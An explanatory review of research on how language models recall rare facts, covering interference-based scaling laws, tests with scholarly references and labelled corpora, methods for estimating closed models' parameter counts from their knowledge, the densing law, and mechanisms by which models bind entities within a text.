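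One proposed explanation for why larger models recall rarer facts involves interference between stored features. A network can represent each feature, such as a word or a fact about a person, as a direction in its internal representation space. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more features than that by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, because reading out one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

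Random directions overlap less in higher dimensions. The squared overlap between two random unit vectors in N dimensions averages 1/N, so a typical overlap is about 1/√N, or 0.032 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,000.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) showed how this could produce a scaling law. They trained a small network to pass a long list of features, some more frequent than others, through a much narrower layer and then reconstruct the list. They controlled how much superposition the network used by adjusting a training setting called weight decay. With little superposition, the network kept the most frequent features and dropped the others, and its loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong superposition, it kept all the features, and its loss was roughly inversely proportional to the layer's width over a wide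 range of frequency distributions.

They then examined four families of real language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model's output layer has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and the mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/width. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the −1 of the small network. Hoffmann's models gave a similar result. Their parameter counts grow as width to the power 2.52, so their exponent of 0.35 for parameters is equivalent to 0.88 for width.

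This is fairly good evidence that interference between tokens falls with width and contributes to the loss. Liu and colleagues measured the directions of tokens in a single layer and did not test recall of facts, so it is still a hypothesis that interference also stops a model from recalling a poet's birthplace.

### From interference to a law of recall

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) built a law on that hypothesis in *Predictable Confabulations*. In their account, a model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference.

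They start with the signal, which should be stronger for facts that occur more often in training. They assume that it equals f^b, where f is the frequency of the fact and b an unknown positive constant. The interference is about 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions available for storing facts. The condition for recall is therefore

f^b > 1/√n

To account for model size, they then assume that n grows as P^g, where P is the number of parameters. If n is the model's width, Liu and colleagues' measurements imply that g is about 0.40.

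The researchers could not count exposures to individual facts, so they estimate frequency from S, the number of scholarly publications on a topic. They assume that the k-th most frequent fact within a topic has a frequency proportional to S^d × k^(−z). They estimate z, the exponent of a Zipf-like distribution, at 1.23 from a database of scholarly concepts. The constant d is at most 1, since a new paper usually adds new facts as well as repeating old ones.

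Substituting these expressions into the condition and solving for k gives the rank of the rarest fact that the model can recall:

k* ∝ P^(g / 2bz) × S^(d / z)

Both a larger model and a larger topic push this limit further down the ranking. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a logistic function turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = α log10 P + β log10 S + γ

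The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the data, and α and β are unrelated to Hoffmann's exponents of the same name.

Only one of these steps, the overlap of random directions, is a mathematical result. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the three power laws and the logistic function are assumptions. These assumptions cannot be tested separately with these data because g, b, d and z appear only in combination. A linear function of the same two variables fits nearly as well as the logistic curve (R-squared of 0.57 versus 0.60).

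Two of the derivation's assumptions look doubtful. One is that every fact gets the same interference. In the small networks that Liu's team studied, less frequent features had larger overlaps, so frequency may affect the interference as well as the signal. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists this effect among the reasons models lose rare knowledge, along with tokenizers that break rare names into many pieces.

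The step from k* to a quality score is also doubtful. Smith and colleagues divide k* by a fixed number of facts. If they divided by the number of publications on the topic instead, the share a model recalls would fall as the topic grew, because d/z is less than 1. The law makes more sense as a description of how many well-known works a topic has than of how much of its literature a model knows.

### Testing the law with scholarly references

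To test the law, Smith and colleagues asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics came from six fields and ranged from "Energy", with 8.6 million publications, to "School dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The main analysis covers 16 dense models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Removing duplicates left 3,661 references.

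The automated service SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with online databases. Correct details raised a reference's score and contradicted ones lowered it. The researchers then multiplied the score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic. Smith is a co-founder of SourceVerify, so the other four researchers checked the service against human judgement. It matched human judgement on 94 percent of 301 ratings, and every mismatch was a real paper it had failed to confirm.

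The smallest models mostly made references up. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B named an author called Smith on all 24 topics.

With P in billions of parameters, the fitted constants are α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. The law accounts for 60 percent of the variation in scores across 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone accounts for 42 percent, and topic frequency adds 18. The standard errors are small (0.09 for α and 0.04 for β), but they were calculated as if the 384 scores were independent. Each model contributes 24 of the scores, so the true uncertainty is larger.

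Smith and colleagues also report R-squared values of 0.74 to 0.94 within families. These values come from straight lines fitted to the models' average scores, with size as the only variable. The six published Llama averages alone reproduce the value of 0.94. Averaging removes the differences between topics, so the fair comparison is with the line through the averages of all 16 models. That line has an R-squared of 0.79, which makes the improvement within families smaller than it seems. Two of the families contribute only three models each.

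The slopes of these lines show how much the average score rises when a model becomes ten times larger.

| Family | Models | Gain in quality per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0.22 |
| Llama | 6 | 0.22 |
| Gemma | 4 | 0.24 |
| Qwen | 3 | 0.37 |

The Qwen slope is steep mainly because its smallest model scored close to zero. The other three slopes are similar, but models of the same size score differently across families. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B only 0.05, while Gemma 4 needed about 31 billion parameters to match Llama 3.1 8B. A difference in training recipe can evidently affect recall as much as a fourfold difference in size.

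### Trading size against frequency

The fitted law shows how much larger a model must be to make up for a topic's rarity. For a model with 100 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 publications, x = 1.48 × 2 + 0.46 × 4 − 5.19 = −0.39, and the predicted quality is 0.40. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Parameters | 100 publications | 10,000 publications | 1,000,000 publications |
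|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 100 billion | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 400 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The model with 400 billion parameters does as well on a topic with 100 publications as the one with 100 billion does on a topic with 10,000. In general, if a topic has a tenth as many publications, a model must be about twice as large to achieve the same recall, since 10^(0.46/1.48) is 2.05. For a model a tenth the size to achieve the same recall, the topic would need about 1,650 times as many publications.

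The law's predictions are less reliable for larger models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion total parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, where the law predicts 0.91, but 0.43 on the topic with 32 publications, where it predicts 0.56. Smith and colleagues estimate that scoring 0.90 on that topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. But their published constants give about 33 trillion, and changing α by one standard error while holding the other constants fixed gives 18 trillion or 66 trillion instead. All of these estimates are tens of thousands of times smaller than 10^18, which was for a different task.

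### Publications and exposures

The number of publications on a topic is a weak proxy for how often a given paper appeared in a model's training data, which nobody outside the companies knows for most of these models. The count comes from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and includes works whose title or abstract matches the topic. It also reflects how many works a model can choose from. A model asked for ten references on health can pick the most famous of 8.5 million works, but ten correct references on rural school dropout would be nearly a third of everything published on the topic.

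The fitted constants point to the same problem. In the derivation, α/β equals g/(2bd), and the signal grows as S to the power bd. With α/β at 3.2, ten times as many publications would strengthen the signal by only 15 percent if g is 0.40, and by 43 percent if g is 1. The more likely explanation is that a tenfold increase in publications brings far less than a tenfold increase in mentions of any one paper, although it may instead be that repetition strengthens a memory very slowly.

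Citation counts are probably a better guide to how often the training text mentions a paper, and they suggest that larger models can recall papers that are mentioned less often. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten models, a tenfold increase in size reduced the median by about 55 percent.

### Counting exposures with LMEnt

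*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) removed much of this guesswork by training models on text with labelled entities. The text is English Wikipedia, with 3.6 billion tokens and about 400 million labelled mentions of more than 7 million entities. The labels distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team, and cover indirect mentions such as "the team". The 12 models have 170 million, 600 million or 1 billion parameters and were trained for between one and six passes through the data. Because every model saw the same text, differences between sizes cannot come from differences in data.

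They tested the models on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy best, ahead of page views, the usual measure of popularity, and mentions of either entity alone. This supports the way Kandpal's team counted documents. It also means that Calderon's comparison, which relies on page views, probably measures the effect of exposure only roughly.

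Larger models were better at recalling facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer ones. This could still fit the law of Smith and colleagues, in which size helps at every frequency, because a logistic curve is nearly flat at the bottom and models this small would show almost no gain on rare facts. Testing whether size does help with rare facts would require much larger models trained on the same labelled text.

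Training on more text improved recall of rare facts even without more parameters. The LMEnt models answered 7.4 percent of all PopQA questions correctly. OLMo-2-1B, which is about the size of the largest LMEnt model, answered 13.9 percent, and Gottesman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to rare facts. OLMo-2-1B had trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens, over a thousand times as many as in one pass through the LMEnt corpus. The largest models of 2022 trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. The growth in training text since then probably explains part of why the 10^18 forecast has done so badly.

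Even when the counts are accurate, frequency only partly explains which facts a model recalls. Between checkpoints, the 1-billion-parameter LMEnt model learned some facts that had appeared in only 1 to 10 passages and forgot others that had appeared in more than 1,000. It recalled the most frequent facts better when the text named both entities instead of using pronouns or descriptions.

### How many exposures a fact needs

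In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models trained on natural text rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer. Most of the improvement in recall came between about 10 and 100 exposures.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that models needed fewer presentations to memorise rarer sequences. In 12-layer models, a sequence ten times further down the frequency ranking needed only about a fifth as many. The exponent relating presentations to rank was the same for models of every size, but the pattern extended to rarer sequences in larger models. In the extreme case, the largest one-layer models could memorise a new sequence after a single presentation. Exposures late in training may therefore contribute more to memorisation than early ones, a difference that a signal based only on frequency does not capture.

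Recall also depends on what else is in the training data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) trained models of several sizes on a mixture of invented biographies and ordinary web text. At a fixed share of biographies, small models recalled almost none of them, but above a critical size accuracy rose quickly to more than 60 percent. Below that size, longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20 percent of the mixture, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times. By comparison, 1,000 exposures were enough for Allen-Zhu and Li's models to store 2 bits per parameter.

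Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. The total loss is lowest when each bit of capacity is used where it reduces the loss most. A bit used for a biography reduces the loss in proportion to how often that biography appears. A bit used for web text reduces the loss by less and less as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. Storing a biography therefore becomes the better use of capacity only once the model is large enough that another bit used for web text would reduce the loss by less.

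The critical frequency therefore falls as a power law in model size. If the loss on web text falls as capacity to the power −a, one more bit of capacity reduces the loss by an amount proportional to capacity to the power −(a + 1). With Hoffmann's value of 0.34 for a, a model with ten times the capacity could learn facts that are about 22 times rarer. The law from Smith's team gives a far larger factor of 1,650 in publications, which is another sign that publications and exposures are very different quantities.

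The sudden jump may also be compatible with the smooth curve. All the biographies in a mixture are equally frequent, so they become worth learning at about the same model size. Real facts differ widely in frequency and would become worth learning at different sizes, so average recall over many of them would rise gradually.

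## Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Many leading developers keep the number of parameters in their models secret. If recall of rare facts grows regularly with size, researchers can estimate a closed model's size by testing what it knows and working out how large a model with that much knowledge would usually be. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tried this in April 2026 in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. The paper became known for its estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, six times as many as the largest model used to fit the curve. A reanalysis brought the figure below 2 trillion, and Li later revised the paper. The two versions use different scoring, so their figures are not interchangeable.

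### Seven tiers of questions

The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. In the easiest tier, a model might have to name the capital of Norway; in the third, the year of the Battle of Hastings; in the fifth, the year Eliot, Maine, was founded; and in the seventh, the country that contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada). GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, most of them easy, because a model cannot reliably write questions about facts it does not know. For harder ones, Li took 557 facts from Wikidata and 345 computer scientists from publication databases. A model has to name each scientist's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author, so a lucky guess at the subfield earns only half credit. Li calls such facts incompressible because nobody can work them out from other facts, so a model must store each one.

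Six "landmark" models determine the tiers. From weakest to strongest, they are four Qwen models with 0.5 billion, 7.6 billion, 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, Kimi K2.5 with about 1 trillion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size Google has not disclosed. Each question goes into the tier of the weakest landmark that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier holds questions that none of them could answer. Li dropped about 15 percent of candidate questions because a weaker landmark got them right and a stronger one got them wrong.

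The steepness with which scores rise with size is mostly a result of this design, not a discovery about models. Kimi K2.5 is about 2,000 times as large as the smallest landmark, which is 3.3 tenfold increases, and the test is built so that it can answer four more tiers. Four of the seven tiers are worth 57 percentage points, so scores should rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase. Li's fitted lines rise by 15 to 16. The better evidence for a regular trend is that dozens of models not used to set the tiers fall close to the same line.

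Li explains the straight line similarly. Accuracy on each of the seven tiers follows a logistic curve with its own midpoint. Because the midpoints are spread out along the size axis, the average of the curves is nearly straight over a wide range.

### From accuracy to parameters

In the first version, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Li averaged the scores within each tier, then averaged the seven tiers. A line fitted to 89 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, had an R-squared of 0.917:

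accuracy = 0.147 × log10(N) + 0.132

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. Solving for N gives the estimate of size:

N = 10^((accuracy − 0.132) / 0.147)

GPT-5.5 scored 71.9 percent. The exponent is (0.719 − 0.132) / 0.147 = 3.99, which gives 10^3.99 billion, or about 9.8 trillion, parameters. Li's figure of 9.7 trillion comes from unrounded constants.

Dividing by a small slope turns small errors in accuracy into large errors in size. An error of five points changes the exponent by 0.05 / 0.147 = 0.34, which changes the size estimate by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.2. The estimate for GPT-5.5 would have been about 21 trillion parameters if it had scored five points higher, and 4.4 trillion if it had scored five points lower. The open models scatter around the line with a standard error of 4.2 points, so a 90 percent prediction interval extends about 7 points either way, or a factor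 of 3 in size. For GPT-5.5, that interval is 3.2 trillion to 28.7 trillion parameters.

Even this wide interval is valid only if closed models depart from the line no more than open ones do, which is doubtful because models differ in how readily they refuse to answer. In the fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 88 percent of questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 54 percent. Sonnet 4 scored 6.7 points lower overall, which under the formula corresponds to a model about a third of the size. Li attributes most of this gap to refusals rather than missing knowledge.

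The interval also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data, where Li had very few open models to check it. The problem is clearest in the sixth tier, where DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the fit, scored 1 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 38.5 percent. Much of GPT-5.5's lead therefore came from questions for which there was almost no information about how accuracy grows with size.

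### The floor and the ambiguous questions

Two outside researchers reran Li's code and found that it replaced negative tier scores with zero, although the paper said it did not. This floor mostly helps small models, which tend to guess when they don't know the answer. A model that gets 5 percent of a hard tier right and 95 percent wrong should score −90 percent, but with the floor it scores 0. Raising small models' scores flattens the line relating accuracy to size, so each point of accuracy corresponds to a larger change in size.

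They also flagged 131 questions, or 9.4 percent, as ambiguous or wrong. Of these, 86 were about computer scientists who shared a name with another researcher, which is a quarter of all the questions about scientists. Another 45 were Wikidata questions in which at least three entities had the same name. Two had disputed or outdated answers, such as the highest peak in Bangladesh, where newer surveys suggest a different mountain is higher. Penalising wrong answers makes these questions more harmful, because a model can lose a point for knowing about the other person.

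Removing the floor alone reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning from 8.8 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion. Removing the flagged questions as well reduced it to about 1.5 trillion. The slope roughly doubled, to 28 points per tenfold increase in parameters, but the models scattered more widely around the fitted line, so R-squared fell to about 0.8 and the 90 percent interval widened from a factor of 3 to a factor of 5.7.

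| Model | Actual parameters | Li's first version | Replication, both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 424 billion | 760 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 billion | 3,121 billion | 680 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Undisclosed | 4,042 billion | 1,132 billion |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | 4,088 billion | 1,330 billion |
| GPT-5.5 | Undisclosed | 9,659 billion | 1,458 billion |

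Comparison with models of known size does not show that the corrected estimates are accurate. The correction changed the estimate for Kimi K2.5 from three times too large to a third too small, and the model's score was already inflated because it was a landmark. The two researchers regard the figure of 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 as a sign of how unreliable the method is, not as a confident estimate.

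### Li's reply and the revised paper

Li accepted the criticism and explained that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and questions over about four days, and that nobody else had reviewed them before publication. Li also concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The reply included estimates for 12 combinations of penalty, floor and calibration models. The estimates ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and from 6.4 trillion to 40.8 trillion for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The fit to open models barely helped to choose between the combinations. Scoring with no penalty had an R-squared of 0.908 and put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 15.1 trillion, while the original scoring had an R-squared of 0.917 and put it at 40.8 trillion.

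In the revised version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li drops the penalty. A score is now the share of correct answers, averaged over the tiers, so it cannot be negative and a floor would have no effect. Li also removed 89 questions, leaving 1,311. The new line, fitted to 93 open models, has an R-squared of 0.91 and rises by 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86 percent of predictions were within a factor of 3. The 90 percent prediction interval extends about a factor of 3 in either direction. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of roughly 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion. Li presents this estimate as a measure of effective capacity, not an exact count.

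Dropping the penalty leaves researchers with fewer choices to make, but the test now favors models that guess over those that decline to answer, because lucky guesses raise the score. Claude Opus 4.7 often declines, and its estimated size fell from 4.0 trillion parameters in the first version to 0.54 trillion in the revision, well below the first version's 90 percent interval.

In Li's own comparison, even the ranking of models by estimated size depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, GPT-4.1 appears to be about four times as large as Opus 4.7 (2.2 trillion parameters against 0.54 trillion). With a 2-point penalty and a floor, Opus 4.7 appears slightly larger (1.5 trillion against 1.3 trillion).

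The change in scoring also undermines a claim about what larger models won't be able to do. In the first version, Li called the seventh tier a "hard ceiling" because only two of 188 models scored above 1 percent on it. In the revision, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning gets 28 percent of that tier's questions right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 percent. Some questions changed between versions, but the original scoring probably hid many correct answers, because its penalty and floor gave a zero to any model with more wrong answers than right ones.

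### Other ways to estimate size

Another weakness of Li's method is that two models of the same size may have seen different amounts of text about Maine towns or computer scientists. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tried to avoid this by using texts that nearly every model has seen many times. Nikolić gave each model fragments of 37 well-known works, such as *Hamlet* and the Bible, and had it predict the next word. Each model received 444 accuracy scores, covering different texts and fragment lengths. Nikolić combined the scores into the single number that best separates the models, then fitted size as an exponential function of that number.

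For 19 dense models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, the fit had an R-squared of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of 2 of the true size. The method worked less well on mixture-of-experts models. It underestimated 15 of the 16 tested, by up to a factor of 5. For these models and for closed ones, Nikolić therefore offers only a lower bound, which is the greater of half the estimated size and the size of the largest dense model that the model in question clearly beats. The bound was correct for all 16 mixture-of-experts models.

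| Model | Li's first version (90% interval) | Nikolić, estimate | Nikolić, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 trillion (1.8 to 15.6 trillion) | 866 billion | 433 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (0.7 to 6.4 trillion) | 122 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0 trillion (0.3 to 3.1 trillion) | 163 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4o | 720 billion (241 billion to 2.1 trillion) | 139 billion | 111 billion |
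| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 billion (22 to 194 billion) | 99 billion | 49 billion |

The gap between the two estimates for GPT-4.1 is hard to explain by architecture alone, even though Nikolić's is only a lower bound. Li's figure, 2.2 trillion in both versions, is 18 times Nikolić's, while the worst underestimate among the open models was fivefold. At least one of the methods is probably far off for this model. Nikolić's estimate would be too low if OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 not to reproduce famous texts, and Li's would be too high if the training data were unusually rich in the kinds of facts used in the test.

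Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates GPT-4o's size from the speed and price at which OpenAI serves it. The estimate is around 200 billion parameters, which the article says could easily be wrong by a factor of 2. This is much closer to Nikolić's estimate than to Li's 720 billion, although its range overlaps with the bottom of Li's interval.

Confirmed sizes for closed models are rare. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that Elon Musk had given the size of xAI's Grok 4 as 3 trillion parameters. Li's first version estimated 3.2 trillion, and the revision estimated about 2.0 trillion. Both estimates are good by this method's standards, but the first version's interval ran from 1.1 to 9.4 trillion, so one success is weak evidence that the method is accurate.

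### Total parameters and knowledge

Three of Li's findings still held after outside researchers checked them: accuracy rises with the logarithm of model size, total parameters predict accuracy better than active parameters do, and accuracy at a fixed size has not improved over time.

In the first version, total parameters accounted for 79 percent of the variation in scores among 37 mixture-of-experts models, and active parameters for 51 percent. In the revision, which uses 41 models, the figures are 67 and 41 percent. These figures somewhat exaggerate the advantage of total parameters, because most of the models have between 10 billion and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers R-squared. When the fit was used to predict the size of a model left out of it, the median error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active parameters. Still, the finding that total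 parameters are the better predictor agrees with the controlled experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li.

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about which architecture stores more. In Li's revision, mixture-of-experts models score 2 to 4 points higher than dense models of the same total size, but Allen-Zhu and Li found that dense models held more per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison is the fairer test of architecture because their models all learned from the same kind of data, while Li compares commercial models that differ in many other ways.

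### Rare facts and the densing law

On many other benchmarks, newer models do as well as older ones that are much larger. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this trend with a quantity they call capability density:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same score. Its density is that count divided by its actual parameter count. If a model with 2 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 3.

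To find the effective size, Xiao and colleagues trained six reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a power law relating parameter count to loss on the benchmark answers. These models were too small to score much above chance, so the researchers used larger open models to fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to score. With both curves, they can convert a model's score to a loss, and that loss to a number of parameters.

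They applied this to 29 open models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density achieved so far grew exponentially, doubling about every 3.3 months, with an R-squared of 0.93. In one of their examples, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched Mistral-7B, released about four months earlier, with 35 percent of the parameters. The same team developed MiniCPM, according to Tsinghua University.

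The 3.3-month figure is less certain than the general direction. The effective sizes of large models depend on extrapolating from reference models with fewer than a billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues also assume that the reference models train on 1 trillion tokens, so a newer model trained on many times more text can appear denser without using its parameters better.

Li tested whether rare facts follow the same trend by adding release date to the regression of accuracy on size. If density doubled every 3.5 months, a slightly slower rate from a later version of the densing law, accuracy at a fixed size should rise by more than 1 point per month. In the first version of Li's analysis, which covered 96 open models released between September 2023 and April 2026, accuracy changed by −0.10 points per month (95 percent interval −0.31 to 0.08). The outside researchers repeated the test with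 and without the floor, with adjustments for developer and model family, and without the landmark models. The change stayed within 0.4 points per month of zero every time.

Li's first version also includes the same regression for four established benchmarks, using scores that developers published.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 points |
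| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions across many subjects | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | Exam questions across many subjects | 30 | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |

One would expect this pattern if better training makes reasoning more compact but cannot do the same for arbitrary facts. The sample is only ten models, but there is also almost no gain on SimpleQA, an independent test. The result limits the scope of the densing law, since Xiao and colleagues did not test recall of rare facts separately, but Li's claim that it falsifies the law is too strong.

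The revised figures are more compatible with slow improvement. With 100 models and no penalty, Li finds a gain of 0.13 points per month, with a 95 percent interval of −0.04 to 0.33. At the upper end, the number of parameters needed for a given level of recall would halve about every 14 months. That is far slower than the densing law's rate, but over several years it would greatly affect estimates of a model's size based on what it knows.

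The lack of a clear gain is somewhat surprising, because newer models generally train on more text, which helped with rare facts in the LMEnt comparison. This may be because many recent models are already close to the limit on bits per parameter, or because developers have added mostly code, mathematics and other text that mentions few rare entities. Li's regression cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, a developer could improve recall of rare facts by changing the training data, without making the model larger.

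## How models keep entities apart and update them within a text

If a text says that Marta's suitcase is red, a model cannot recall the colour from its weights, because no training text contains it. The model has to link red to Marta in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token as it reads. Most language models are transformers, which revise these lists layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers study what the activations at a token contain by patching, which means copying them from one run of a model into another and seeing how the answer changes.

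### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models a short text that puts Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", a model has to connect Bob with Thailand and not with France. They found that models do this with a shared label for each pair, which they call a binding ID. The activations at a name or a country are roughly a sum of two vectors:

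activation at "Bob" = vector for Bob + second name ID

activation at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + second country ID

When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose ID matches Bob's.

Experiments that swapped activations in LLaMA 30B support this account. Feng and Steinhardt first ran the model on another text, with different people and countries, and copied the activations of its first country over those of "France". The model then placed Alice in the new country and kept Bob in his original one. Next, they altered the signal that encodes each token's position, so that Alice and Bob traded places. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not just pairing each name with the nearest country.

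In the most direct test, Feng and Steinhardt changed only the IDs. They estimated the difference between the first and second IDs by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the representation of one country and subtracted it from that of the other. This should make the model pair Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answers.

| IDs switched | Original answer for Alice | Original answer for Bob |
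|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Countries and names | 97% | 99% |

Switching both sets of IDs restored the original answers because each name matched its own country again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The same IDs work for many kinds of text. In a three-person version of the capitals task, IDs taken from a task about fruit gave 80 percent accuracy and IDs from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent, compared with 88 percent for the capitals task's own IDs and 33 percent for guessing. But Feng and Steinhardt describe one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. They also found that IDs lie in a continuous space. The model reliably distinguishes pairs whose IDs are far apart but confuses those whose IDs are close together.

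Feng and Steinhardt report binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families, and switching the IDs worked better as the models grew. Part of this trend may only reflect better task performance, since a model that cannot match people with countries has no correct answers to reverse. Larger models in these families also tend to have more layers and use more numbers to represent each token, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two matters.

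### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

When a text has only two or three pairs, a binding ID can be little more than a clause number. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested texts with up to 20 clauses and found that models also use two other kinds of information.

In their example, one text reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieved its answer, into the run on the first text. They then used the new answer to infer what those activations contained.

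| Mechanism | Information in the copied activations | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The answer is in the second clause | Jam |
| Lexical | The answer is in the clause with Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The answer is the word "pie" | Pie |

Models need the reflexive mechanism because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", a model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so the activations at "Tim" contain no information about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore cannot search for a name marked with tea. Instead, it copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea" and retrieves it from there when answering. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes first in its clause and more on the lexical mechanism when it comes last.

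The positional mechanism works well at the beginning and end of a list but poorly in the middle. In Gemma 2 2B, with 20 clauses, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers when it pointed to a middle clause. Many of the other answers came from nearby clauses, as if the model had only a rough idea of the position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this with a formula for the score of each clause i:

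score(i) = positional weight × bell curve centred on clause p + lexical weight if i = l + reflexive weight if i = r

where p, l and r are the clauses that the three mechanisms point to. The bell curve is narrow for the first clauses, wide in the middle and narrower again towards the end. Suppose its standard deviation is half a clause. The neighbours of the right clause then get 14 percent as much positional score as the right clause does. With a standard deviation of two clauses they get 88 percent, and the model can hardly tell them apart by position.

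This formula reproduced the model's probabilities for the possible answers with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only an exact clause number scored 0.44, which was worse than the 0.50 from giving every clause the same probability.

The signal becomes noisier as clauses are added because their position codes overlap more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the clause number from the activations. It easily recognised the first and last clauses but confused the middle ones more as the list grew from 5 clauses to 20. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that models confuse IDs that are close together.

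In ordinary text the mechanisms point to the same clause, so a precise lexical or reflexive signal can make up for an imprecise positional one. This works less well in long texts. When the researchers put filler sentences between the clauses, up to 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first clause. The researchers suggest this may be why models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

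All nine models tested, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, mixed the mechanisms in much the same way. The positional mechanism grew stronger with model size in the Qwen family, but even the largest models did not rely on it alone.

### Slots for the current and previous entity

Binding IDs and clause numbers label one entity at a time. In *Slot Machines* (April 2026), Bogdan and Lindsey asked whether the activations at a single token can describe two entities at once. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", for example, the activations at the end of the second sentence might still represent Alice's height.

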